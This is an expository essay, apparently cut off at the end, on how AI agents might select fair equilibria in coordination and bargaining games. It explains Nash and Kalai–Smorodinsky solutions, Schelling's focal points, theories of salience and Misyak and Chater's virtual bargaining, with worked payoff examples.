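# How AI agents might select fair equilibria through implicit bargaining and focal points

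## Several stable outcomes and the question of fairness

Equilibrium selection is the problem of working out which of several stable outcomes the parties will reach when each chooses separately. It arises in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which what one party gets depends on what the others do, such as when drivers meet on a narrow road, firms settle a contract, or countries divide the cost of a treaty. Many of these situations can end well in more than one way, and the parties often disagree about which is best. People often settle the matter without negotiating, by picking the outcome that stands out, doing what they would have agreed to had they talked, or exchanging a few non-binding messages.

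AI agents face the same problem. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that separately train systems to negotiate on their behalf and then deploy them without coordinating. Even if both systems are built to cooperate, they may fail to reach an agreement because they aim for different ones. If they do reach one, whether it is fair depends partly on what "fair" means.

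### Three games

A game consists of players, each player's choices, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each result. A payoff matrix shows these for two players. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the cell where they meet lists player 1's payoff followed by player 2's. In the three matrices below, which come from Stastny and colleagues, two people want to go to a concert together and must choose separately between Bach (B) and Stravinsky (S). If they go to different concerts, both get nothing.

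| Pure coordination | Player 2: B | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: S | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Player 2: B | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: B | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: S | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Player 2: B | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the pure coordination game, neither player minds which concert they attend. In both versions of Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, though each would rather attend the other's favorite together than go alone.

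A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players choosing B is a Nash equilibrium in all three games, because a player who switches to S alone drops to 0. Both choosing S is another. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by switching to match the other.

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if nothing can improve it for one player without making another worse off, and some equilibria are not Pareto-optimal. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) uses a version in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the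 only equilibrium, even though both would be better off if both cooperated.

Everyone can agree on what cooperating means in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in Bach or Stravinsky, where both of the equilibria just described are Pareto-optimal and each player prefers a different one. A game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict is called a bargaining problem. Baumann (2022) points out in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that one agent may consider an outcome fair and cooperative while another considers it unfair exploitation, even when all the payoffs are known.

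### Why rationality alone does not choose

Suppose both players are perfectly rational, know the matrix, and know these things about each other. Player 1 should choose B if player 2 will choose B, and S if player 2 will choose S. Player 2 is in the same position. Misyak and Chater describe the danger that each agent stays "lost in thought" forever, because neither can predict the other's decision before making their own. The concept of equilibrium identifies the pairs of choices that would be stable if the players expected them, but it doesn't explain why they should expect one pair rather than the other.

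Game theorists hoped to derive that expectation from reason alone. The most ambitious attempt was a general theory of equilibrium selection that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) applies it to a pure coordination game with the same payoffs as the one above. Under the theory, each player should randomise. With even odds they would meet half the time and expect 1/2 each, although coordinating would give them 1 each. People often converge on a single option in such cases, so psychology or past experience must be guiding their choice where the payoffs cannot.

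Payoffs can sometimes give a reason to prefer one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 2 to each. A hunter can catch a hare alone, which is worth 1, but gets 0 for hunting stag alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it is better for both players than the other equilibrium. Another criterion, risk dominance, concerns safety. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. At these payoffs the two actions tie, because hunting stag yields 2 half the time, for an average of 1. If a hare were worth 1.5, the hare equilibrium would be risk-dominant while the stag equilibrium remained payoff-dominant,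 so the criteria would conflict and a rational hunter could reasonably follow either. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and gave priority to risk dominance.

Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in the asymmetric concert game. No equilibrium is better for both players, so payoff dominance does not apply. The risk dominance test for asymmetric games multiplies the amounts each player would lose by deviating alone. The product is 4 × 1 at Bach and 2 × 2 at Stravinsky, so the two tie.

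### Private dice and a shared coin

The asymmetric game has a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises with odds that leave the other indifferent between B and S. If player 2 chooses B with probability *q*, player 1 expects 4*q* from B and 2(1 − *q*) from S, which are equal when *q* = 1/3. If player 1 chooses B with probability *p*, player 2 expects *p* from B and 2(1 − *p*) from S, which are equal when *p* = 2/3.

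The players therefore meet at Bach with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and at Stravinsky with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. They match 4/9 of the time and fail to match 5/9 of the time. Player 1 expects 4 × 2/9 + 2 × 2/9 = 4/3, and player 2 expects 1 × 2/9 + 2 × 2/9 = 2/3. Either player would have done better to accept the other's preferred outcome, since player 1 gets 2 at Stravinsky and player 2 gets 1 at Bach.

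The waste arises because the two players randomise independently. They can avoid it by choosing between the equilibria with a random signal that both see, such as the toss of a fair coin. If heads means Bach and tails means Stravinsky, the players always match, and their expected payoffs are the averages of the two equilibria, 3 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2. Nobody needs to enforce the arrangement, because after heads, for example, each player expects the other to be at Bach and would get 0 anywhere else. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives traffic lights as an everyday example.

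A coin only partly solves the selection problem. Both players must see it, expect the other to follow it, and agree on which side means Bach. The equilibria in which everyone ignores the coin also remain. If there is no public signal, players can sometimes create one by exchanging messages.

### Ranking the outcomes

A welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for all the players together. In the asymmetric game, maximising the sum of the payoffs leads to Bach, where the sum is 5, compared with 4 at Stravinsky. Maximising the minimum, the payoff of whoever does worse, leads to Stravinsky, where the minimum is 2, compared with 1 at Bach. Both rules are impartial in that swapping the players' names would not change the ranking. But if player 1 acts on the sum and player 2 acts on the minimum, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this kind of clash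 normative disagreement, and it can arise between agents that developers have trained on different welfare functions.

Some equilibria fail every reasonable test of fairness. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game whose equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second is Pareto-optimal and Player 2 slightly prefers it, but no impartial welfare function would rank it first, because swapping the players' payoffs gives (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10). Impartiality narrows the choice further in symmetric games. In the (3, 2)/(2, 3) game, using a shared fair coin to choose between the equilibria gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5. This is optimal under every impartial welfare function, though it can tie with other outcomes, since the payoffs sum to 5 whenever the players match. In asymmetric games, reasonable people can disagree about which outcome is fairest.

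The sum of payoffs is a poor guide when it favours an outcome that one player would reject. Misyak and Chater consider a choice between (10, 1) and (5, 5). The sum is higher at (10, 1), but they expect both players to see that the player getting 1 would never agree to it. This assumes the players cannot share the payoffs afterwards. If they could, and trusted each other to do so, it would make sense for both to choose the larger total.

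Bargaining theory concerns what agreement two people should reach, given what they can achieve together and what happens if they fail to agree. The payoffs they get without an agreement form the disagreement point, from which gains are measured. Here it is (0, 0), the result of a mismatch. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set four conditions for a solution. No available alternative should be better for both players. If the situation is symmetric, they should gain equally. Removing options the players would not have chosen should not change the solution. The solution also should not depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. Nash proved that only maximising the product of the two players' gains meets all four conditions.

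Nash's example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who have goods but no money. Under the product rule, the best trade is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

In the asymmetric concert game, the product of the players' payoffs is 4 at both pure equilibria, so without a coin, maximizing it does not select between them. If the players share a coin that lands on Bach with probability *x*, player 1's expected payoff is 2 + 2*x* and player 2's is 2 − *x*. The product of these is largest at *x* = 1/2, where it is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so the Nash solution is to use a fair coin.

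Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from different axioms. It starts from the most each player could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point, which in the concert game is 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. The rule then gives both players the same fraction of their maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here the fraction is three quarters, so the outcome is again (3, 1.5).

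The two rules can select different agreements. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* uses a set of possible agreements with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The Nash solution is (1, 1), where the product is largest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (4/3, 2/3), because player 1 could get at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. The dispute is over whether opportunities a player does not take should count in that player's favour.

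### Whose units?

Player 1's payoffs in the asymmetric game are 4 and 2. Halving them turns (4, 1)/(2, 2) into (2, 1)/(1, 2), which is a symmetric game. This doesn't change player 1's preferences. Bach is still twice as good as Stravinsky, player 1 would still accept the same gambles, and the mixed equilibrium has the same odds. But the sum is now 3 at both concerts and the minimum is 1 at both, so the sum no longer favors Bach and the minimum no longer favors Stravinsky.

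The table shows the outcome of each rule before and after the change, when the players can flip a coin with any odds they like. The last row shows equality of sacrifice, under which both players fall short of their best outcome by the same amount. Rachmilevitch (2012) discusses this rule alongside equality of gain in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

| Rule | Payoffs (4, 1)/(2, 2) | Player 1's payoffs halved |
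|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Bach: (4, 1) | Tie between Bach, Stravinsky and any coin |
| Largest minimum | Stravinsky: (2, 2) | Fair coin: (1.5, 1.5) |
| Largest product (Nash) | Fair coin: (3, 1.5) | Fair coin: (1.5, 1.5) |
| Equal fraction of the best (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Fair coin: (3, 1.5) | Fair coin: (1.5, 1.5) |
| Equal sacrifice | Coin with 2/3 on Bach: (10/3, 4/3) | Fair coin: (1.5, 1.5) |

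Halving player 1's payoffs halves every product, so the ranking by product doesn't change. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree here because both require equal gains in a symmetric game and are unaffected by a change of units, and this game is a symmetric one in different units.

Anyone who uses the sum, the minimum or equal sacrifice thus assumes that a unit of payoff to player 1 is worth the same as a unit to player 2. Rachmilevitch likens adding payoffs that have no common scale to adding apples to oranges. This is a practical concern for artificial agents, because a developer who doubles all of an agent's rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best for that agent but can change which outcome the sum rule selects.

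This doesn't mean that one should always use the product. If the payoffs are dollars, (3, 1.5) gives one party twice as much as the other, and a rule that disregards units can't take that into account, though many people would think it relevant. When the bargainers can pay each other in money, and money is a good measure of what each gains, Nash's own solution gives them equal money profits.

### What "fair" can mean

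Several of the outcomes above could be called fair, in different senses. One sense is that both players get equal payoffs. In the asymmetric game, (2, 2) is the only pure equilibrium that is fair in this sense, and only if the two players' units are comparable. Equal payoffs can also be wasteful. In the (2, 1)/(1, 2) game, the mixed equilibrium gives each player 2/3, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it fair for that reason, but both players would get more by going to the same concert, whichever one it was.

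A procedure can be fair even when its outcome favors one player. A coin toss, for example, gives both players' preferred outcomes the same chance. Nash noted that a "fair bargain" might consist of using a chance method to decide who gains. A person who cares about procedure can accept (4, 1) if it came from a fair toss but object to it if player 1 simply insisted on it.

When the same players meet repeatedly, fairness can also mean that outcomes even out over time. In the symmetric game, alternating between the unequal outcomes gives each player an average of 2.5 without a coin toss. Stastny and colleagues built a richer case in a grid world where a red and a blue agent collect coins. The agents can collect some coins only together, which benefits one of them more. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the others. The total payoff is highest if they always collect the joint coins.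 Under a welfare function that also penalises inequality, it is better if the disadvantaged agent can sometimes take a coin of its own without retaliation. Evening out over time still leaves the problem of units, since strict alternation in the (4, 1)/(2, 2) game gives player 1 an average of 3 and player 2 an average of 1.5.

Being arbitrary is different from all of these. A convention is a pattern of play that each person follows because the others do, even though another pattern would also have worked, and in that sense it is arbitrary. *Convention for One* (2026) gives the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if the group settles on one. In the pure coordination game this arbitrariness harms nobody, because both players get 1 whichever concert becomes the custom. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 analysis still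 dominates the subject, built a similar condition into his definition, requiring that everyone have approximately the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.

When interests conflict, an arbitrary convention determines who wins. Suppose a phone call is cut off, the person who rings back has to pay, and both people would rather pay than not talk. A custom that the original caller rings back spreads the cost if both people start calls equally often. A custom that the junior colleague rings back always charges the same person. Each custom is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. The economist Robert Sugden gives a starker example of a property convention. Two people want the same item, and the rule is that whoever already holds it will fight for it while the other gives way. The rule prevents harmful fights and is self-sustaining, but it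 gives the whole item to whoever happened to get there first.

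## Theory of focal points, the outcomes that stand out

The property convention works because both people can see who holds the item and each expects the other to act on that. This makes possession a focal point, an outcome that players choose because it stands out to each of them and each expects it to stand out to the others. This quality of standing out is called salience, and it need not come from the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that people use focal points to coordinate when they cannot talk, and that much open negotiation also ends at them.

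### Meeting without a plan

Schelling's first case is a couple who lose each other in a department store. To meet again, they need to think of a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

Schelling tried similar puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample. In each puzzle, the players succeed only if they give the same answer.

| Puzzle | Most common answer |
|---|---|
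| Call heads or tails | Heads, 36 of 42 people |
| Tick one square in a grid of sixteen | Upper left corner, 24 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1, two-fifths of people |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000, 12 of 41 |
| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50, 36 of 41 |

What stands out depends on who the players are. Schelling also asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He suspected that the station was popular because he had found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut.

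People also coordinate more easily on a prominent option if it is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

### When interests conflict

Schelling then gave the players different preferences. In one game, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, A gets $2 and B gets $3 if both choose tails, and a mismatch pays nothing. These are the payoffs of the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. Heads favours A, but 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose it. Schelling argued that the disadvantaged player goes along because the other player expects it, and holding out would probably leave both with nothing.

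The focal point helped A but gave B almost no benefit. If every A played every B, they would match 58% of the time, and the average payoffs would be about $1.66 for A and $1.25 for B. If each player tossed a private coin instead, both would average $1.25. If they shared one fair coin, each would have an expected payoff of $2.50.

Schelling argued that people need such clues even when they can talk. In most negotiations, both sides prefer any agreement within some range to no agreement. Within that range, each side would rather concede than lose the deal and suspects the same of the other, so neither has a firm reason to hold out at any particular point. Talks end where neither expects the other to retreat further. A negotiator who drops from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who drops to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond,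 Schelling said he designed the New York puzzle to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. He connected it with his argument that open negotiations also need something to lead people to a common expectation.

His examples from real bargaining include round prices, offers to split the difference, and settlements that copy an earlier one. Several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on a 50–50 formula within a few years after the Second World War. Countries funding the United Nations relief agency UNRRA settled on contributing 1% of their gross national product each.

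Such cases cannot separate salience from other causes. The 1% formula was also what the United States wanted, as Schelling acknowledged, and a 50–50 split might reflect fairness or equal bargaining power. He replied that people also settle on equal division without communicating. When two players had to write down claims to $100 and would get nothing if their claims totaled more than $100, 36 of 40 people claimed exactly $50. This shows that equal division can coordinate people who cannot argue or apply pressure, but they may still choose $50 because it seems fair.

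### Precedent and common knowledge

David Lewis made precedent central to his account of convention. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces his ideas to Schelling's work on pure coordination games. If people face the same problem repeatedly, the solution they reached last time stands out. Each person repeats it because they expect the others to, and every repetition strengthens that expectation. For example, in Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone service cut off calls after a few minutes, and by custom the original caller rang back.

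Precedent does not fully determine what to repeat. Suppose the original caller has always rung back and, by chance, has always been the older of the two. The history fits both "the original caller rings back" and "the older person rings back." The first time a younger person's call drops, these rules conflict, and precedent helps only if the same rule comes to both people's minds. A convention therefore depends on salience even after it has a history.

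Lewis also required that a convention be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003) notes that he is widely credited with formulating this idea first. People don't have to think through the infinite series, because a public event can support all of it at once. If two people at a table hear someone announce a rule, each has reason to believe that the other heard it and has reason to believe the same of them.

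Theorists disagree about how much common knowledge coordination requires. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which two players' computers automatically confirm each other's messages, any of which may get lost. However many confirmations arrive, the players never quite have common knowledge, and because a mismatch brings a loss, rational players may never risk the action that would be best for both. In evolutionary models, however, populations can settle into some conventions without common knowledge as people repeat what has worked, though strangers meeting for the first time have no such habit to rely on.

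### Why choose what stands out?

Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they name the same one. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 match, so players who choose at random succeed 1% of the time. Every match is a Nash equilibrium with the same payoff, so the players can't use the payoffs to choose between numbers.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished three ways a number might stand out. It has primary salience for a player if it comes to mind when they pick without any reason, as a lucky number might. It has secondary salience if the player expects it to have primary salience for the other player. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule, such as "name the smallest number", that would lead both players to the same answer if they both used it.

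Imagine that 12% of people picking a number freely would say 7, 6% would say 1, and no other number would get more than 5%. Two people who pick freely will rarely match. A player who expects the other to pick freely should say 7, which gives a 12% chance of matching. If both players reason this way, they always match. A player looking for a rule may say 1 instead, because lucky numbers vary from person to person but there is only one smallest number.

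Level-*k* theory builds secondary salience into a general model of reasoning. Level-0 players choose without considering the other player, and players at each higher level choose the best response to the level just below. In the related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Here everyone above level 0 says 7, but this depends entirely on what level-0 players do. If they choose uniformly at random, every number has a 1% chance of matching, and higher-level players have no reason to prefer any of them.

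The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed team reasoning, in which each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" Each player finds the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, then does their part. This is how a player arrives at 1 in the example. Team reasoning can also rule out equilibria that best-response reasoning can't. If matching on 1 paid $10 and matching on 2 paid $1, both naming 2 would still be an equilibrium, but team reasoners would reject it because both would do better by naming 1.

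A different game separates the theories more clearly. Each player chooses one of 100 cards, and each sees them in a different order, so they can't use position to coordinate. Ninety-nine cards look identical and pay each player $10 if both choose the same one. The other card has a star and pays each player $9 if both choose it. Against someone choosing at random, an unmarked card earns 10 cents on average and the starred card earns 9 cents, so a level-1 player takes an unmarked card. Two level-1 players match only 1 time in 99 and earn about 10 cents each on average, while two team reasoners both take the star and earn $9 each. The predictions coincide again if level-0 players tend to choose the star, so a test also needs evidence about what people pick when they aren't trying to coordinate.

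*Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tests team reasoning against what it calls a "less exotic" explanation, that players choose the best response to others choosing at random. The evidence does not clearly favour one theory. In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in another.

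### The description a player has in mind

Bacharach's variable frame theory addresses how players see their options, which these explanations leave open. A frame is the set of attributes a player thinks about, such as colour or shape, and it depends on things like perception. In *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) describe players who choose rationally, but whose frames determine which game they are playing.

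*Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose from a row of five bottles, one hock-shaped and four claret-shaped. Each player gets 1 if they choose the same bottle. A player who notices shape has three options: choose the hock bottle, pick a claret bottle at random, or pick any bottle at random. The table shows each player's expected payoff.

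| | Hock bottle | Any claret bottle | Any bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hock bottle | 1 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Any claret bottle | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Any bottle | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Each of the three options is an equilibrium if both players use it. Payoff dominance selects the hock bottle because it gives both players a higher payoff than the other two. A player who doesn't notice shape has only the last option, and can't wonder whether the other player is thinking about shape, since that would require having noticed it.

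If every bottle also has its own colour, there are five more equilibria with a payoff of 1, such as both choosing the red bottle. Bacharach's theory excludes these with a further principle, symmetry disqualification. Colour divides the bottles into five groups of one, with nothing to favour red over green, but shape still singles out the hock bottle. Bacharach and Stahl considered both principles insecure because they had little experimental support.

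Their alternative combines frames with level-*k* reasoning. A level-0 player who notices shape first picks one of the two shapes with equal odds, then picks a bottle of that shape at random. The hock bottle is therefore chosen with probability 1/2 and each claret bottle with probability 1/8. A level-1 player who notices shape will choose the hock bottle if there is any chance that the other player notices shape too. In this version, a slight unreasoned bias at the lowest level is enough for the higher levels to coordinate. Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice* instead combines frames with team reasoning.

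In the number game, a player who thinks about the length of the numbers would pick 100, because it is the only one with three digits. A player who thinks about counting would pick 1, because it comes first. Two players with these different frames would win nothing, even if both were excellent team reasoners, because they would name different numbers.

### Scoring salience

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) defines focal points formally. A salience function *S* gives each Nash equilibrium *e* a score *S*(*e*) of zero or more, and a focal point is an equilibrium with the highest score. The scores can also be scaled to add up to 1 and read as a player's probabilities of choosing each equilibrium.

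If both players have the same salience function, there is always at least one focal point, since a finite list of scores has a maximum. If several equilibria tie for the highest score, one way to break the tie is to add a small random amount *η*(*e*) to each score. If these amounts come from a continuous distribution, the probability that two totals are equal is zero, so a single equilibrium has the highest total. Both players must use the same random amounts, which makes this method a version of the shared coin. If each drew their own, they could select different equilibria.

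A unique focal point may not exist when the players' scores differ. Suppose only 1 and 100 are serious candidates. Player 1 gives them scores of 3 and 1, and player 2 gives them 1 and 3. If each player chooses the number they score highest, they never match. If they choose in proportion to their scores, they match with probability 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is worse than the 1/2 they would get by tossing private coins. Knowing about the difference doesn't necessarily help, because they also miss if both defer to the other's favourite. Aharon and colleagues see this as a risk for AI agents built on different models, since agents that are each competent alone may find different things salient.

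Players with different scores can still agree if the options have a suitable structure. Aharon and colleagues divide the equilibria into groups, called orbits, whose members are equally salient to a given player. If only one orbit has a single member, that member can serve as the focal point. For example, if players group the numbers from 1 to 100 by number of digits, 100 can be the focal point because it is alone in its group. If they group them by distance from the middle, there is no such number, because every number has a partner (1 pairs with 100, 2 with 99). With the numbers from 1 to 99, 50 would have no partner and could be the focal point. If several orbits have a single member, the players must also agree on which of those members is most salient.

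The model defines a focal point once the scores are known, but it doesn't explain where the scores come from. One way to measure them is to ask people to spread their bets across the alternatives. *Identifying the Ranking of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Schmidt, 2019) proposes a method of this kind that recovers each person's ranking of the alternatives, which can't be recovered from a single choice.

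### Four cues

Designers of artificial agents need a usable account of what stands out. Sarit Kraus, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Maier Fenster considered how automated agents could use focal points when communication is scarce, in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (2000). They identified four cues, which apply to the number game as follows:

- **Uniqueness:** the option is the only one with some property. 100 is the only number with three digits.
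- **Uniqueness complement:** the option is the only one without some property. 1 is the only number without a prime factor.
- **Centrality:** the options are symmetric around it. No number from 1 to 100 qualifies exactly, though 50 does in the range from 1 to 99.
- **Extremeness:** the option has the most or the least of some feature. 1 and 100 both qualify.

The cues can point to different answers, so agents that use them need a shared order of priority. In one instruction to language models, Aharon and colleagues ranked uniqueness first, then extremeness, centrality and uniqueness complement. Agents also need a shared list of properties, because every number is unique in some way if the property is contrived enough, and "without a prime factor" could equally count as a property that only 1 has. The cues therefore narrow the search only for agents that already describe the options in similar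 ways.

### When is a focal point fair?

An equal split often stands out. In the $100 game the players are in identical positions, and claiming $50 each is both the obvious choice and what Nash's symmetry condition requires. But Schelling did not think such outcomes were especially fair. In his view, an equal split seems fair only because the players know nothing that would count against it, such as who needs the money or where it came from. Splitting the difference over a kidnapper's ransom is just as simple mathematically, but few people would call it fair.

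Other sources of salience favour whoever happens to be in the right place. If two parachutists who dislike walking must meet at the only house on the map, the one who landed closer to it walks less. A player can also benefit from knowing less. In a version of the problem where A knew B's location but B did not know A's, virtually all the A's walked the whole way and most of the B's stayed put.

The status quo can have the same effect. In another of Schelling's games, one player's sheet had an X and the other's was blank. Each could change their own sheet, and if exactly one X remained, its holder got $3 and the other got $2. Most players in both roles left their sheets alone, which gave the larger prize to whoever had started with the X.

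Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a numerical example of a property convention like Sugden's. Two people can each claim an item or defer. A lone claimant gets 9 and the other gets 0, two claimants lose 1 each, and if both defer they get nothing. With no custom to guide them, they can play a mixed equilibrium in which each claims with probability 9/10 and expects 0, because the losses from fights cancel out the gains. If everyone recognises one of them as the owner, that person gets 9 and the other still gets 0, so ownership makes one better off and neither worse off. If each were the owner half the time, both would average 4.5.

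Two principles of fairness can also conflict. Schelling asked people to imagine that A earns $100 a year, B earns $150, and they must together pay $25 in tax. Each writes down a share without talking. If the shares add up to at least $25, each pays what they wrote, and if not, each pays the full $25. Equal shares would be $12.50 each, and shares in proportion to income would be $10 and $15. Of the people asked, 7 of 10 in A's position and 5 of 6 in B's chose the proportional split.

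If each followed the principle that suited them better, A would offer $10 and B would offer $12.50. The total would be $22.50, and both would have to pay $25. This is normative disagreement, and it costs each of them more than accepting the other's principle would.

In the tax game, most people chose the proportional split because the question mentioned little besides income. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most people in both positions switched to equal shares, which moved $2.50 of the bill from the richer person to the poorer one without anyone arguing for it. Whoever presents a problem can therefore influence which fair outcome stands out. Schelling noted that a committee dividing costs is already constrained by whether its instructions refer to "dues" or "taxes", and by which figures its staff have prepared.

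## Theory of virtual bargaining, or acting on an imagined agreement

In Schelling's tax game, people's choice of split depended on which details the question mentioned. They could instead have imagined negotiating a split. If both players can work out what they would agree to, each can carry out their part of the deal without actually negotiating. Misyak and Chater call this virtual bargaining, and propose it both as a way to choose between equilibria and as a description of how people reason.

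Many everyday understandings seem to work like this. *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2021) describes someone at a bank lending a pen to a person who needs to sign a form. Neither says that the borrower must return the pen after signing, or that the lender can't demand payment afterwards. Both know they would have agreed to these terms if either had raised them.

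### From an imagined negotiation to a choice

Misyak and Chater's theory has three steps:

1. List the feasible agreements. An agreement is a pair of strategies, one for each player, and it is feasible if neither player could gain at the other's expense by breaking it.
2. Rank the feasible agreements by the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point, as in Nash's bargaining solution.
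3. Carry out one's own part of the agreement that ranks highest.

In the earlier choice between (10, 1) and (5, 5), suppose that both players get 0 if their choices don't match. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both are feasible. The products of the payoffs are 10 × 1 = 10 and 5 × 5 = 25, so virtual bargainers choose (5, 5).

Every Nash equilibrium is feasible, because a player who can't gain by deviating can't gain at the other's expense. But some feasible agreements are not equilibria, because the theory allows agreements that a player could gain by breaking, as long as breaking them wouldn't hurt the other player.

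In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not a feasible agreement, because either player could defect and leave the other with the lowest payoff. Virtual bargainers therefore defect, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. Misyak and Chater acknowledge that their theory doesn't directly explain why so many people cooperate when they play this game once.

### The Boobytrap game

Misyak and Chater designed a game in which the best feasible agreement is not an equilibrium. It is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, in which a player cooperates and also gives up 1 unit of payoff to set a trap that harms the other player if they defect. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only one player's payoffs.

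| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other sets the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Defect | 40 | 20 | −100 |
| Set the trap | 29 | 9 | 29 |

Setting the trap always yields 1 less than cooperating, so it is never a best response. If neither player will set it, the game reduces to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each player 20.

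If the players could discuss what to do, they would both like to cooperate and get 30, but neither could trust the other not to defect. If both agree to set the trap, each gets 29, but a player who then defects gets −100. A player who cooperates without setting the trap gains 1, but this doesn't reduce the other's payoff. The agreement is therefore feasible, and it is much better for both than the equilibrium. The product of their gains over (20, 20) is 9 × 9 = 81.

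They can do slightly better by setting the trap only some of the time. Suppose a player cooperates with probability *p* and sets the trap with probability 1 − *p*. The other player expects 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 140*p* − 100, from defecting and gets 30 for certain from cooperating. Defecting is worse when 140*p* − 100 < 30, or when *p* < 13/14. Each player can therefore deter defection by setting the trap with probability just above 1/14, or about 7% of the time. Each then expects about 29.93, and the product of their gains rises to about 98.6.

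Players have to set a weaker trap more often. If the trap left a defector with 25 instead of −100, the condition would be 40*p* + 25(1 − *p*) < 30, so each player would have to set it more than two thirds of the time. This prediction distinguishes virtual bargaining from theories in which people aim for their best response but sometimes make mistakes, which imply that people always cooperate more often than they set the trap, because cooperating always gives a higher payoff.

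Misyak and Chater suggested another test, in which a coin toss decides whether the other player cooperates or defects. People who set traps because they enjoy coming out ahead should still set them. Virtual bargainers should set far fewer, since no one can make an agreement with a coin. People seldom defected against human partners in the original game, but that alone doesn't show that they were imagining a negotiation.

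The theory also has to explain why anyone sets the trap. A player who expects the other to be deterred could skip it and save 1. If both players think this way, neither sets a trap and there is no deterrent.

### Preparing for the worst case

A later version of the theory deals with this problem. In *Collusion in Bertrand vs. Cournot Competition* (2018), Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater assume that each player judges an agreement pessimistically. The player considers two possibilities. Either the other player keeps the agreement, or the other player expects them to keep it and makes the most profitable response. The lower of the resulting payoffs is the agreement's worst payoff. For player *i*, it is

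*w*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) = min{*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ), *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ))},

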